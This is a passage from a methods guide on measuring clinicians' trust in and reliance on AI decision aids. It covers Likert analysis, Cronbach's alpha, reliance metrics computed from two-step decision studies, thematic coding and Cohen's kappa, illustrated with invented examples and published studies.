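Trust was significantly higher for stable patients than for each of the other three patient groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. The same people gave all four ratings, so differences between groups of respondents cannot explain the gap. If the survey had asked only "Do you trust AI recommendations?", some clinicians might have pictured a stable patient and others a patient on a ventilator.

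Trust may depend on the decision as well as the severity of the illness. Darla and colleagues also discussed a case of septic shock with five physicians and advanced practice providers, who were sceptical about AI advice on routine steps, such as the first fluids, but more open to it for complex decisions, such as choosing a drug to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their answers suggest that a rating item should specify both the patient and the decision.

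The survey was about AI in general, and 35 of the 57 clinicians had never used AI in clinical practice. Their answers therefore describe expectations rather than experience with a particular aid. For the invented intensive-care aid, a better item would be "I would trust this aid's prediction for a stable patient under 80". Experts could answer it after the last case, along with a matching item about patients over 80.

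### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Researchers often support a trust score with *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how consistently people answer the items of a scale. For a scale with *k* items, the formula is

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the total scores vary widely, so the fraction becomes small and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually consider values of .70 and above acceptable.

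Alpha also rises with the number of items. If items have equal variances and an average correlation of .6, three items give an alpha of .82 and 12 give .95. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even when its items are only moderately related.

A high alpha does not prove that the items measure trust. Darla and colleagues combined three statements into a trust scale with an alpha of .743. One statement was that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust. A clinician who distrusts AI because nobody has explained its outputs could agree with that statement.

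With few respondents, alpha is also very imprecise. Scharowski and colleagues had 2,970 completed questionnaires, and the 95% confidence interval for the trust items' alpha ran from .94 to .95. If 12 experts answered a 12-item scale and alpha came out at .80, a standard formula would give an interval from about .58 to .93, so the scale's reliability could be anywhere from poor to excellent. A single expert who overlooked the negative wording could change alpha considerably.

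Alpha can also be low when all 12 experts trust the aid about equally. Their total scores then hardly differ, so small random differences between items account for more of the variation in those scores. An alpha from a large validation study with the same wording is more informative than one from a small study. Researchers can report their own value with its interval, but they should not drop items to improve it.

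### Analysing ordered answers

Answers to a Likert item such as "I can trust the aid" are *ordinal*, meaning that they have an order but the steps between them may not be equal. A slight improvement in the aid may be enough to move a doctor's answer from 3 to 4, while a move from 6 to 7 may mean that the doctor would stop checking the aid. Researchers should therefore first show how many people chose each option.

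| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Department B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Both departments have a mean of 4.0 and a median (the middle value) of 4, but the doctors in A are all lukewarm, while those in B are split into two camps. Reporting the standard deviations, 0.67 and 2.58, would show that ratings vary more in B, but not that they form two groups. The researchers should find out what the five sceptics in B have in common. They may have seen the aid make the same mistake.

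The median doesn't require assuming that the steps between ratings are equal, but it is coarse and can hide differences between items. Darla and colleagues asked clinicians to rate eight general statements about AI from 1 to 5. Seven had a median of 4, although the share of clinicians who agreed ranged from 54% to 79%.

Percentages of agreement lose information too. For patients in intensive care, 25 of the 57 clinicians (44%) would trust AI, about seven would strongly distrust it, and the other 25 or so chose one of the two options in between. The percentage does not distinguish between the last two groups.

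Statisticians disagree about whether to average ordinal answers. Critics object that a mean depends on the numbers attached to the options. If a 7 stands for much more trust than a 6 and should count as 9, the mean in department B rises to 4.4 while the mean in A stays at 4.0, so the two are no longer equal even though the answers are the same. Defenders reply that means are easy to understand and that tests based on them usually lead to the same conclusions as more complicated methods. They also point out that a score averaged over 12 items has many possible values and behaves much more like an ordinary measurement than a single answer does.

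An *ordinal model* does not assume equal steps between options. It assumes that each person has an underlying level of trust and chooses a higher option when that level passes a threshold. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, along with how far a condition, such as a new version of the aid, moves people up or down. It can also allow for some experts giving higher ratings than others throughout. But it needs a reasonable number of answers for each option, and ten experts will leave some of the seven options unused. A basic ordinal model would also find no difference between departments A and B, because it estimates only an overall shift up or down.

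With five to twenty experts, simple methods are usually best. Researchers can average the items of a validated scale, provided they also plot each expert's score. For single items, they should report how many people chose each option. If experts rate their trust twice, researchers can count how many ratings rose, fell or stayed the same. In a hypothetical study of 16 experts, ratings might rise for nine after they use the aid, stay the same for four and fall for three. These counts are easier to interpret than a rise in the mean from 4.6 to 5.0, and researchers can then look more closely at the three experts whose trust fell.

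### When a lower score is better

High trust in an unreliable aid is dangerous. When the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, a low trust score was the right response. Researchers call trust *calibrated* when it matches how trustworthy the system is. A trust score therefore needs to be read alongside the aid's accuracy, preferably for each group of patients separately.

Suppose two groups of doctors attend different training sessions and rate their trust in the invented intensive-care aid on a scale from 1 to 7, separately for patients over 80 and for younger patients.

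| | Younger patients | Patients over 80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy | 85% | 60% | |
| Trust after training A | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.45 |
| Trust after training B | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.50 |

The doctors who took training B have understood where the aid is weak, and they trust it as much as the other doctors do where it is strong. If the developers compared only the averages, they would still choose training A. No formula converts 60% accuracy into a correct trust rating, so researchers cannot say that 3.5 is right, but they can predict before the study that trust should be clearly lower for patients over 80, and then check whether it is. To find out whether the doctors also reject more of the aid's wrong predictions for these patients, researchers need to look at the doctors' decisions.

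## Measuring reliance from the decisions themselves

Researchers can measure reliance by comparing experts' decisions with the aid's advice and, for some measures, with the correct answers. The calculations below use an invented study in which twelve experts each judge ten yes-or-no cases, such as whether a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. For each case, they record a first decision, see the aid's advice and record a final decision. The aid is correct on eight of the ten cases, so the experts receive correct advice 96 times and wrong advice 24 times.

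| Advice | First decision | Decisions | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 120 | 94 | 26 |

Participants changed their decisions only when the aid disagreed with them. The aid disagreed in 46 cases, giving right advice in 30 and wrong advice in 16.

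### From counts to rates

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Needs a first decision? | Needs the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice / all decisions | 98/120 = 82% | No | No |
| Switch rate | Changes to the aid's answer / first decisions that differed from it | 24/46 = 52% | Yes | No |
| Over-reliance | Final decisions that match wrong advice / all wrong advice | 14/24 = 58% | No | Yes |
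| Under-reliance | Final decisions that reject right advice / all right advice | 12/96 = 12.5% | No | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice | 18/30 = 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first decisions kept against wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice | 10/16 = 62.5% | Yes | Yes |

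The measures that need a first decision require a two-step workflow. Researchers can calculate the other three in a one-step study such as AICare's.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the last two measures. Both run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. A low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance on the AI, and a low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance on it (*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, 2025).

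The experts' accuracy rises from 82 right decisions out of 120 (68%) to 94 (78%). The aid alone is right 96 times (80%), so the experts would have done slightly better by copying it. They fell short because they decided correctly ten times when the advice was wrong but rejected right advice 12 times. Schemmer and colleagues give a general condition for beating the aid. People who don't change their decision when the aid agrees with them can beat it only if they keep right answers against wrong advice more often than they keep wrong answers against right advice.

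These measures suit decisions with a fixed set of options. If experts instead estimate a risk as a percentage, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far experts move towards the aid's estimate as a share of the gap between that estimate and their own first one. A doctor who starts at 20%, sees an estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, a weight of 25%.

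### Why agreement alone misleads

The 82% agreement rate overstates how much the experts relied on the aid, because 74 of the 98 agreements already existed before they saw its advice. An expert who ignored the aid completely would still have agreed with it in 62% of cases, on average. Spillner and colleagues call this share the match rate and point out that when it is high, agreement can be high even if people very rarely change their minds. For the same reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports accuracy separately for cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. In the invented study, accuracy in those cases was 61% (28 of 46).

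Agreement also fails to show whether people followed the right advice. The three groups below start from the same first decisions.

| Group | Wrong decisions corrected (of 30) | Right decisions given up (of 16) | Agreement | Switch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning experts | 24 | 0 | 82% | 52% | 88% |
| Experts in the invented study | 18 | 6 | 82% | 52% | 78% |
| Misled experts | 8 | 16 | 82% | 52% | 62% |

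All three groups switched 24 times, so neither agreement nor the switch rate can distinguish them. The misled experts were less accurate after seeing the advice than before.

Agreement is still useful when nobody knows the right answer, provided that researchers also report the match rate.

### Recognising wrong advice or simply refusing to change

An expert can achieve high relative self-reliance by spotting the aid's errors or by never changing an answer. Researchers can distinguish between the two by comparing how often experts switch after right advice and after wrong advice. If the rates are equal, the experts have shown no sign that they can tell good advice from bad. In the invented study, experts switched in 60% of disagreements when the aid was right and 37.5% when it was wrong.

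Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows why this comparison matters. They asked 200 crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI aid. The advice was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. One group saw only the aid's answer, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced that answer.

| | Answer only | Answer with highlighted words |
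|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People who saw no highlighted words mostly kept their first answer whatever the aid suggested, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as evidence that this group could recognise wrong advice. These participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice about 28% of the time, and corrected a wrong answer after right advice about 30% of the time. With highlighted words, the rates were about 31% and 39%, so that group may have been slightly better at telling good advice from bad. However, the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = .05), and the task was so hard that people barely beat chance on their own.

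The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues show the same pattern more strongly. When they disagreed with the advice, they switched in only 10% of cases where it was right, but in 14% of cases where it was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 86%).

A clear gap between the two switching rates does not prove that people spotted the aid's mistakes. Experts are often more confident when they are right, so they may keep right answers because they feel sure of them, without examining the advice. Researchers who collect a confidence rating with the first decision can check whether the gap remains among answers given with similar confidence.

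Explanations can also increase acceptance of advice in general. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance than explanations based on features alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. A single appropriate-reliance score would have hidden the lack of improvement in overriding wrong advice. For yes-or-no decisions, such a score is the same as accuracy, because following right advice and rejecting wrong advice both produce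 the right answer.

These rates are also hard to calculate for each person in a small study. The 12 invented experts had only 16 chances between them to keep a right answer against wrong advice. An expert whose first answer was wrong in both cases with wrong advice had no such chance, so that person's relative self-reliance would be zero divided by zero. Researchers can pool all the experts' decisions, as in the tables above, but should also report each person's counts, because one stubborn expert could account for more than one of the ten answers kept. The pooled rates are also imprecise with so few decisions.

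### Competing definitions

Two studies can report different over-reliance rates for identical behaviour if they define appropriate reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis identified three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten used what the reviewers call the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision. Another ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The table applies the three sets of labels to the invented study.

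| First decision, advice, final decision | Count | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 66 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
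| Right, wrong, right | 10 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The main disagreement is about the eight decisions in the last row. On the traditional view, these experts over-relied because they accepted wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave these decisions out because the aid only confirmed a mistake the experts had already made. They argue that it matters ethically whether the aid led someone to abandon a right answer or the person could not have solved the case anyway. In defence of the traditional view, a second opinion should ideally lead people to catch their own errors, and an aid that confirms those errors may remove the doubt that would have led a doctor to ask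 a colleague.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. If researchers count all 14 acceptances of wrong advice, over-reliance is 14 of 24, or 58%. If they count only the times experts gave up a right answer, it is six of 16, or 37.5%. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those six decisions by all 46 initial disagreements, which gives 13%. The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, so a reader who saw only the percentages might think they came from different groups of experts.

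The best solution is to publish the counts for every combination of first decision, advice and final decision. The counts take up only a few lines, and readers can use them to calculate whichever measure they prefer.

Raees and Papangelis also found that more of the experiments measured over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (eight). Since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, there is little evidence about normal rates of either among experts. A radiologist with 20 years of experience has better grounds for rejecting an aid than a crowd worker does, so the averages from these experiments are a poor benchmark for a hospital study.

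### What a first decision changes

Twenty of the 22 experiments used a process with two or more steps, but asking people for a first decision can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked on a case may react to advice differently from people who see the advice immediately. Those who answer before seeing the advice may cling to their answer, which could partly explain the low relative AI reliance in the hotel-review experiment.

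Spillner and colleagues tested the effect directly. They recruited 300 people online, and 298 completed the study. Participants imagined working in a student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The simulated aid was wrong about four students. Of those who finished, 152 saw the aid's prediction immediately and 146 made their own prediction first.

The second group, which used the two-step workflow, accepted wrong predictions significantly more often (p = .001). This contrasts with the earlier experiment with photographs of meals, where making a decision first was one of the prompts that reduced over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the aid's prediction. This explanation is speculative, and everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend on those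 particular students. Spillner and colleagues also cite a study of veterinary radiologists in which the two-step workflow made people less likely to agree with the aid.

The workflow can therefore raise or lower over-reliance, and researchers cannot correct for this with a standard adjustment. If a hospital plans to show predictions immediately, a one-step study gives the more realistic over-reliance rate. Such a study records no first decisions, but researchers can use the decisions of similar colleagues working without the aid instead. Suppose that, on cases where the aid errs, 14 of 24 decisions made with the aid are wrong, compared with eight of 24 made by unaided colleagues. The aid has then probably added about six errors, although researchers cannot tell which ones.

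A two-step workflow is better for finding out when and why individual experts change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues regard the resulting rates as approximations of real behaviour, and researchers should report them as such.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Suppose a doctor thinks her own diagnosis has a 55% chance of being right, and knows that the aid is right for 85% of similar patients. If she follows the aid for 100 such patients, she will be wrong about 15 times instead of 45, but an over-reliance measure will count each of those 15 errors as over-reliance.

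*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes between grading reliance by its outcome and grading the strategy behind it. It recommends grading the strategy or dropping the term "appropriate reliance". It adds that when there are more than two options, a person who rejects wrong advice can still choose a wrong answer. In its imaginary task with 1,000 possible answers, two people can always tell whether the AI is right, yet their expected accuracies are 82% and 55%.

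Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, develop the objection mathematically. They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability of choosing the aid's answer when it differs from the person's own:

reliance level = P(final decision = aid's answer | aid's answer ≠ person's own answer)

In a two-step study of yes-or-no cases, a person's reliance level is their switch rate. Guo and colleagues compare it with the reliance level of an ideally rational person who has the same information and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. People over-rely if they are above that level and under-rely if they are below it.

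Guo and colleagues' definition can reverse the diagnosis. In the invented study, over-reliance (58%) seems a much bigger problem than under-reliance (12.5%). But when the experts and the aid disagreed, the aid was right in 30 of 46 cases. If nothing else distinguished these cases, the experts would have done best to switch every time. They switched in only 52% of them, so by this definition they under-relied.

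In practice, experts usually have some information about when the aid is likely to fail. Suppose it is much less accurate for patients over 80.

| Disagreements | Aid right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 about patients aged 80 or under | 25 | 5 |
| 16 about patients over 80 | 5 | 11 |

If age is the only useful clue, a rational expert accepts the aid's answer for the younger patients and rejects it for the older ones. This gives 25 + 11 = 36 right decisions. Adding the 66 on which the expert and the aid were both right from the start brings the total to 102 (85%). The real experts made 94 right decisions, eight fewer.

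Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall into two parts. The experts switched 24 times, while the rational rule requires 30 switches. If they had made all 24 switches on younger patients, they could have expected 20 right answers from switching, one from the six younger patients on whom they kept their own answer, and 11 from the older patients. Adding the other 66 right answers gives 98. Four of the eight missing right answers are therefore due to switching too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and four are due to switching on the wrong patients, which they call *discrimination loss*. They express each loss as a share of what a rational person would gain by combining the two sources rather than always using the better one. Here, that gain is six right answers (102 − 96).

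The two losses call for different remedies. Telling experts how accurate the aid is may correct a general reluctance to use it, but it won't help them notice that an 85-year-old is a risky case. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI in their experiment on law-school admission questions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people did accept the AI's answers more often than was ideal, but lost little by doing so. They lost far more by misjudging which answers to accept. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was much better than the participants. Even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by adding human judgement, so no explanation could have made the participants and the AI together much better than the AI alone.

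Researchers can apply this reasoning in a small study, but they can rarely estimate the losses well. The table by age depends on knowing how often the aid fails for each group, which 46 disagreements over ten patients cannot establish. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with 4,000 decisions and still warn that treating every case as unique exaggerates what a rational person could achieve.

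A simpler safeguard is to ask a panel, before the study, whether each patient's record contains evidence against the aid's wrong advice. Accepting a prediction that contradicts yesterday's blood test is a more serious failure than accepting one whose error nobody could have detected. Schemmer and colleagues draw a related distinction between systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, and random ones, which they cannot. If all of an aid's errors are random and it is more accurate than the expert, following it every time is the best policy, and a relative self-reliance of zero would not be a concern.

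### How far trust predicts behaviour

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, that trust ratings do not closely predict reliance, which is much of the reason for measuring it from decisions. Participants judged from photographs whether the fat content of meals was above a given percentage, with a simulated AI that answered correctly for 75% of the meals. The 65 people who saw explanations worked with two kinds, a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and a set of four similar meals.

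| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the AI with the ingredient lists more, but they accepted 52% of its wrong answers, compared with 37% for the other version. Both differences were statistically significant, and the main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment. A developer who chose between the versions by trust rating would have picked the one whose wrong answers people accepted more often. However, participants probably had little knowledge of their own to rely on, since those without any AI got only 46% right, no better than guessing.

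Trust ratings also depended on the task. When 183 other participants predicted the AI's answer rather than judging the meal themselves, they put more trust in the version with similar meals. Researchers should therefore collect trust ratings after the real task, not after a demonstration or a quiz about the aid.

Spillner and colleagues examined whether people who trust an aid more also follow it more, which differences between two versions do not show. The correlation between trust scores and agreement was .25 (95% confidence interval .14 to .35), so differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement (.25 squared). The correlation between trust and the switch rate was also .25. Participants who thought they knew little about university studies reported lower trust but relied on the aid as much as everyone else.

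*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a higher correlation, .425, between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice. That still leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The correlation may be higher because the questions were about relying on the system, which is closer to following its advice than general trust is.

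Trust may have more influence than weak correlations suggest. Each participant in Spillner and colleagues' study made only 15 decisions, and a rate based on so few decisions is noisy, which weakens its correlation with other measures. The match rate also affects agreement regardless of trust.

Trust can influence behaviour without improving it. In the hotel-review experiment, people with higher trust corrected more of their wrong answers but kept fewer of their right ones. Both effects were small but significant. This is consistent with trust making people more willing to accept advice without helping them judge it. The highlighted words, however, increased relative AI reliance but left average trust almost unchanged (4.40 with them and 4.45 without, on a seven-point scale). Researchers who measured only trust would have concluded that the highlighting made no difference.

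Bogani, Debole and colleagues found a similar gap in two experiments with 705 participants (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026). The model they tested detects features people can understand, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then bases its prediction on them. In one experiment, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight.

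| What participants saw | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and detected features | 83% | 82% |
| Features that participants could also correct | 83% | 83% |

Average trust on the eight-item scale by Hoffman and colleagues did not differ significantly between the three groups with an aid in either experiment. But when the model was wrong in the email experiment, people who saw only its prediction accepted the wrong answer 45% of the time, compared with 32% for those who also saw the features (p = .047).

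In the sparrow experiment, about a third of those who could correct the features never did so. The rest reached 86% accuracy, significantly higher than the 79% reached by people who saw only the prediction. Yet they gave a lower rating to the statement that the system performs better than a novice (a median of 4 rather than 5). They may have trusted the model less because they had found its mistakes. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between whole groups, because people who choose to correct features may be more careful to begin with, and only one of the eight trust items showed a difference. People who corrected features in the email experiment also rated this item lower, although correcting features did not improve accuracy there.

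These participants were members of the public judging meals, reviews, students, emails and birds. Experts' behaviour may match their trust more closely because they know what is at stake, or less closely because they have firm opinions of their own.

### Why researchers should still ask about trust

Study participants have to look at the aid's advice, but doctors at work can often close the window. An aid that people follow in a one-hour session may therefore go unused at work if they dislike it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI, and recommend using such ratings alongside performance measures. The evidence linking these ratings to adoption is still limited, because McGrath and colleagues measured stated intentions rather than long-term daily use.

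Trust ratings can also reveal objections that do not affect the decisions. In 66 of the 120 invented decisions, the expert and the aid were both right from the start. Those decisions would look the same whether the expert found the aid's reasons absurd or brilliant. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. The chief physician in Beijing who lost trust in AICare over its ranking of cystatin C may still have chosen the same risk band as the aid. Her objection is useful to the developers even if it never changed a decision.

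Spillner and colleagues recommend measuring both trust and behaviour where possible. In a small study, researchers can compare each expert's trust score with their decisions. The three experts below are invented.

| Expert | Trust (1–7) | Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | Right first answers given up after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| B | 3.2 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
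| C | 2.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

A and C made identical choices, but probably for different reasons. A may need to see where the aid fails. C already distrusts it and follows it anyway, perhaps because of time pressure, a lack of confidence or a belief that the hospital expects it. Five disagreements are too few to label anyone over-reliant, but the researcher has good reason to ask C about those cases in the interview.

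## Coding and interpreting free responses

If the researcher asks expert C why they follow an aid they distrust, C will answer in a few spoken or written sentences. A study with 16 experts can easily produce hundreds of such sentences. Health researchers often turn them into findings with *thematic analysis*, attaching codes to pieces of text and developing themes from the codes.

Thematic analysis is a family of methods, and researchers who use it disagree about what a theme is and whether two people should find the same themes in the same data. The psychologists Braun and Clarke distinguish three main forms in *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*.

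### Three forms of thematic analysis

| Form | View of the researcher | Coding | Themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding reliability | A source of bias to control | Several people apply the same codebook independently and measure their agreement | Fixed early, often taken from the interview questions |
| Codebook | An interpreter whose judgement shapes the result | A team shares a codebook, usually without measuring agreement | Partly fixed early, sometimes revised during coding |
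| Reflexive | The main tool of the analysis | Often one person, with no codebook and with codes that change along the way | Developed from the codes |

A *codebook* lists the codes with a definition, rules and examples for each. In the coding reliability form, some researchers recommend coders who do not know the research question, so that their expectations cannot influence the codes. A reflexive researcher would see this as discarding useful knowledge, because someone who has worked in intensive care may notice things in a doctor's answer that an outsider would miss. But reflexive researchers have to examine how their background and hopes affect their reading, for example if they helped to build the aid.

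The first two forms usually suit short written answers better. When doctors write one sentence after each case, there is little to interpret and everyone has answered the same question, so a codebook works well. The codebook form also suits a team with several analysts and a tight deadline.

For interviews, the choice between coding reliability and reflexive analysis depends on how the researcher conducts them. Coding reliability works best if everyone gets the same questions in the same order. Reflexive analysis needs detailed accounts. An interviewer is more likely to get these by following up on whatever the participant brings up, since ten minutes of scripted questions would produce very little detail.

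Written answers can still contribute to a reflexive analysis. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 software engineering students who used AI in a semester-long team project. The researchers combined open survey answers with four 90-minute focus groups. The first author, who had taught software engineering and worked in industry, coded both. One of the two resulting themes, "Surrendering Judgment to AI", describes a spiral in which students relied on AI until they were stuck with code they could not understand, and so relied on it even more. The surveys' closed questions had not revealed this.

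### Six phases on eight answers

In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke describe six phases of reflexive analysis: getting to know the data, coding, generating initial themes, reviewing them, defining and naming them, and writing the report. Researchers can move back and forth between phases.

In an invented example, eight doctors use the intensive-care aid from the training script and then answer the question "What made you follow the aid's predictions or ignore them?"

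| Doctor | Answer | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It pointed to rising lactate. I looked, and it was rising, so I went with it." | Checks reason; reason confirmed |
| 2 | "The main reason was 'other factors'. I can't look that up, so I ignored it." | Cannot check reason |
| 3 | "I trust it more than I did this morning." | Growing trust |
| 4 | "It said low oxygen, but that reading was from before we changed the mask." | Checks reason; reason out of date |
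| 5 | "I was in a hurry. It's usually right, so I agreed." | No time to check; relies on track record |
| 6 | "The reasons matched the blood results, which reassured me." | Checks reason; reason confirmed |
| 7 | "I can see how ill someone looks. It can't." | Aid lacks bedside information |
| 8 | "Before I move anyone to intensive care, I want to see where the number comes from." | Wants to check reason; serious decision |

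The researcher begins by reading all the answers several times and noting first impressions, such as how often doctors mention the patient's record. The researcher then codes the answers, and these codes form the right-hand column. The codes stay close to the answers, and one answer can have several codes.

"Trust" would be a poor theme for grouping the codes, because all eight answers have something to do with trust but express no common idea about it. Doctors 1 and 6 were reassured, doctors 2 and 4 were not, and doctor 3 gives no reason. Braun and Clarke call treating a shared topic as a theme one of the most common problems in published work. Their example is a study of patients with multiple sclerosis whose two themes were "facilitators" and "barriers" to talking about stress. They contrast it with a theme from a weight-loss study that is worded as a claim, "weight-loss activity as good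 for every woman". A one-word name is often a sign of the problem, as is a theme that the researcher could have written down before reading any answers.

The codes about checking are more promising. They link the responses of doctors 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and suggest an initial theme: "Doctors trust the aid when they can check its reason."

In the review phase, the researcher compares this theme with the full answers and finds that doctor 4's answer doesn't fit. This doctor could check the reason, but the check undermined the prediction. A better version of the theme is "Doctors trust a prediction when its reason checks out". Doctor 5, who agreed without checking anything, is a *negative case*, someone whose answer goes against the theme. The researcher should keep this answer because it suggests that the theme may apply only when doctors have time, which would be worth asking about in interviews.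 Doctor 7's point about bedside information stays a separate code because one remark isn't enough to show a pattern.

The researcher writes a definition of the theme: doctors compare the aid's reason with the record before they act. A match reassures them, an outdated value puts them off, and they give little weight to a reason they cannot look up. The report would present the theme with quotations and with doctor 5 as the exception. It would describe what doctors say about their decisions, since their stated reasons may not be the true causes.

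This theme is more useful to developers than "trust" because it suggests what to change. They could show the time of each reading next to the reason and remove "other factors".

A researcher interested in responsibility might have built a different theme from the same answers by linking doctors 7 and 8, who both want to judge for themselves before they act. Because themes depend partly on the researcher, Braun and Clarke object to the common phrase "themes emerged", which suggests that themes are already in the data before anyone analyses it.

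Crabtree (2026) disagrees that a topic is a poor result. In *How to Analyse Interviews*, he argues that researchers should look for the topics that speakers themselves develop through a series of related remarks. He says anyone who has mastered the language can recognise these topics without training in social science, which makes the method attractive to developers who have never done qualitative research. On this view, "trust" could be a legitimate heading if the report set out how doctors reasoned about it. However, the method is designed for conversation, and eight separate written answers to one question are not a conversation in which a topic could develop.

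### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two people independently code 40 short answers and decide for each whether the code "checks reason" applies.

| | Second coder applied it | Second coder did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder applied it | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First coder did not | 3 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 13 | 27 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 answers, or 80%. But they would sometimes agree even if they applied the code at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

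kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first coder applied the code to 15 of the 40 answers and the second to 13. By chance, both would apply it to 15/40 × 13/40 = 12% of answers, and neither would apply it to 25/40 × 27/40 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore about 54%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.56 counts as moderate agreement.

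Kappa depends heavily on how common a code is. If both coders had applied the code to only one answer and neither had applied it to 31, with the same eight disagreements, they would still have agreed on 80% of the answers, but kappa would have been just 0.09. Kappa is also imprecise in small studies. For the original 40 answers, a simple approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.83.

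The eight disagreements are often more useful than the score. The coders may find that one of them applied "checks reason" to doctors who merely wanted to check, like doctor 8. They can then clarify the definition and recode all 40 answers. Researchers should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their disagreements, because settling them all would always produce full agreement.

The main reason to measure agreement between coders is that findings should not depend on who did the coding. If a report states that 15 of 40 answers mention checking, readers need to know that a second person would have counted about the same number. This matters especially when the coder helped to develop the aid, because a developer may read a lukewarm comment as praise. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however, because two developers could make the same mistake.

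Braun and Clarke accept agreement scores for coding reliability work but reject them for reflexive analysis. In their view, meaning depends on context and on the person interpreting it, so there is no single correct coding, and an analysis should be judged by its insight rather than its accuracy. They also argue that a codebook limits what a researcher can notice because it fixes the codes before the researcher has understood the data. A second analyst can still help deepen the reading by questioning an interpretation or suggesting another, but the two don't aim for consensus.

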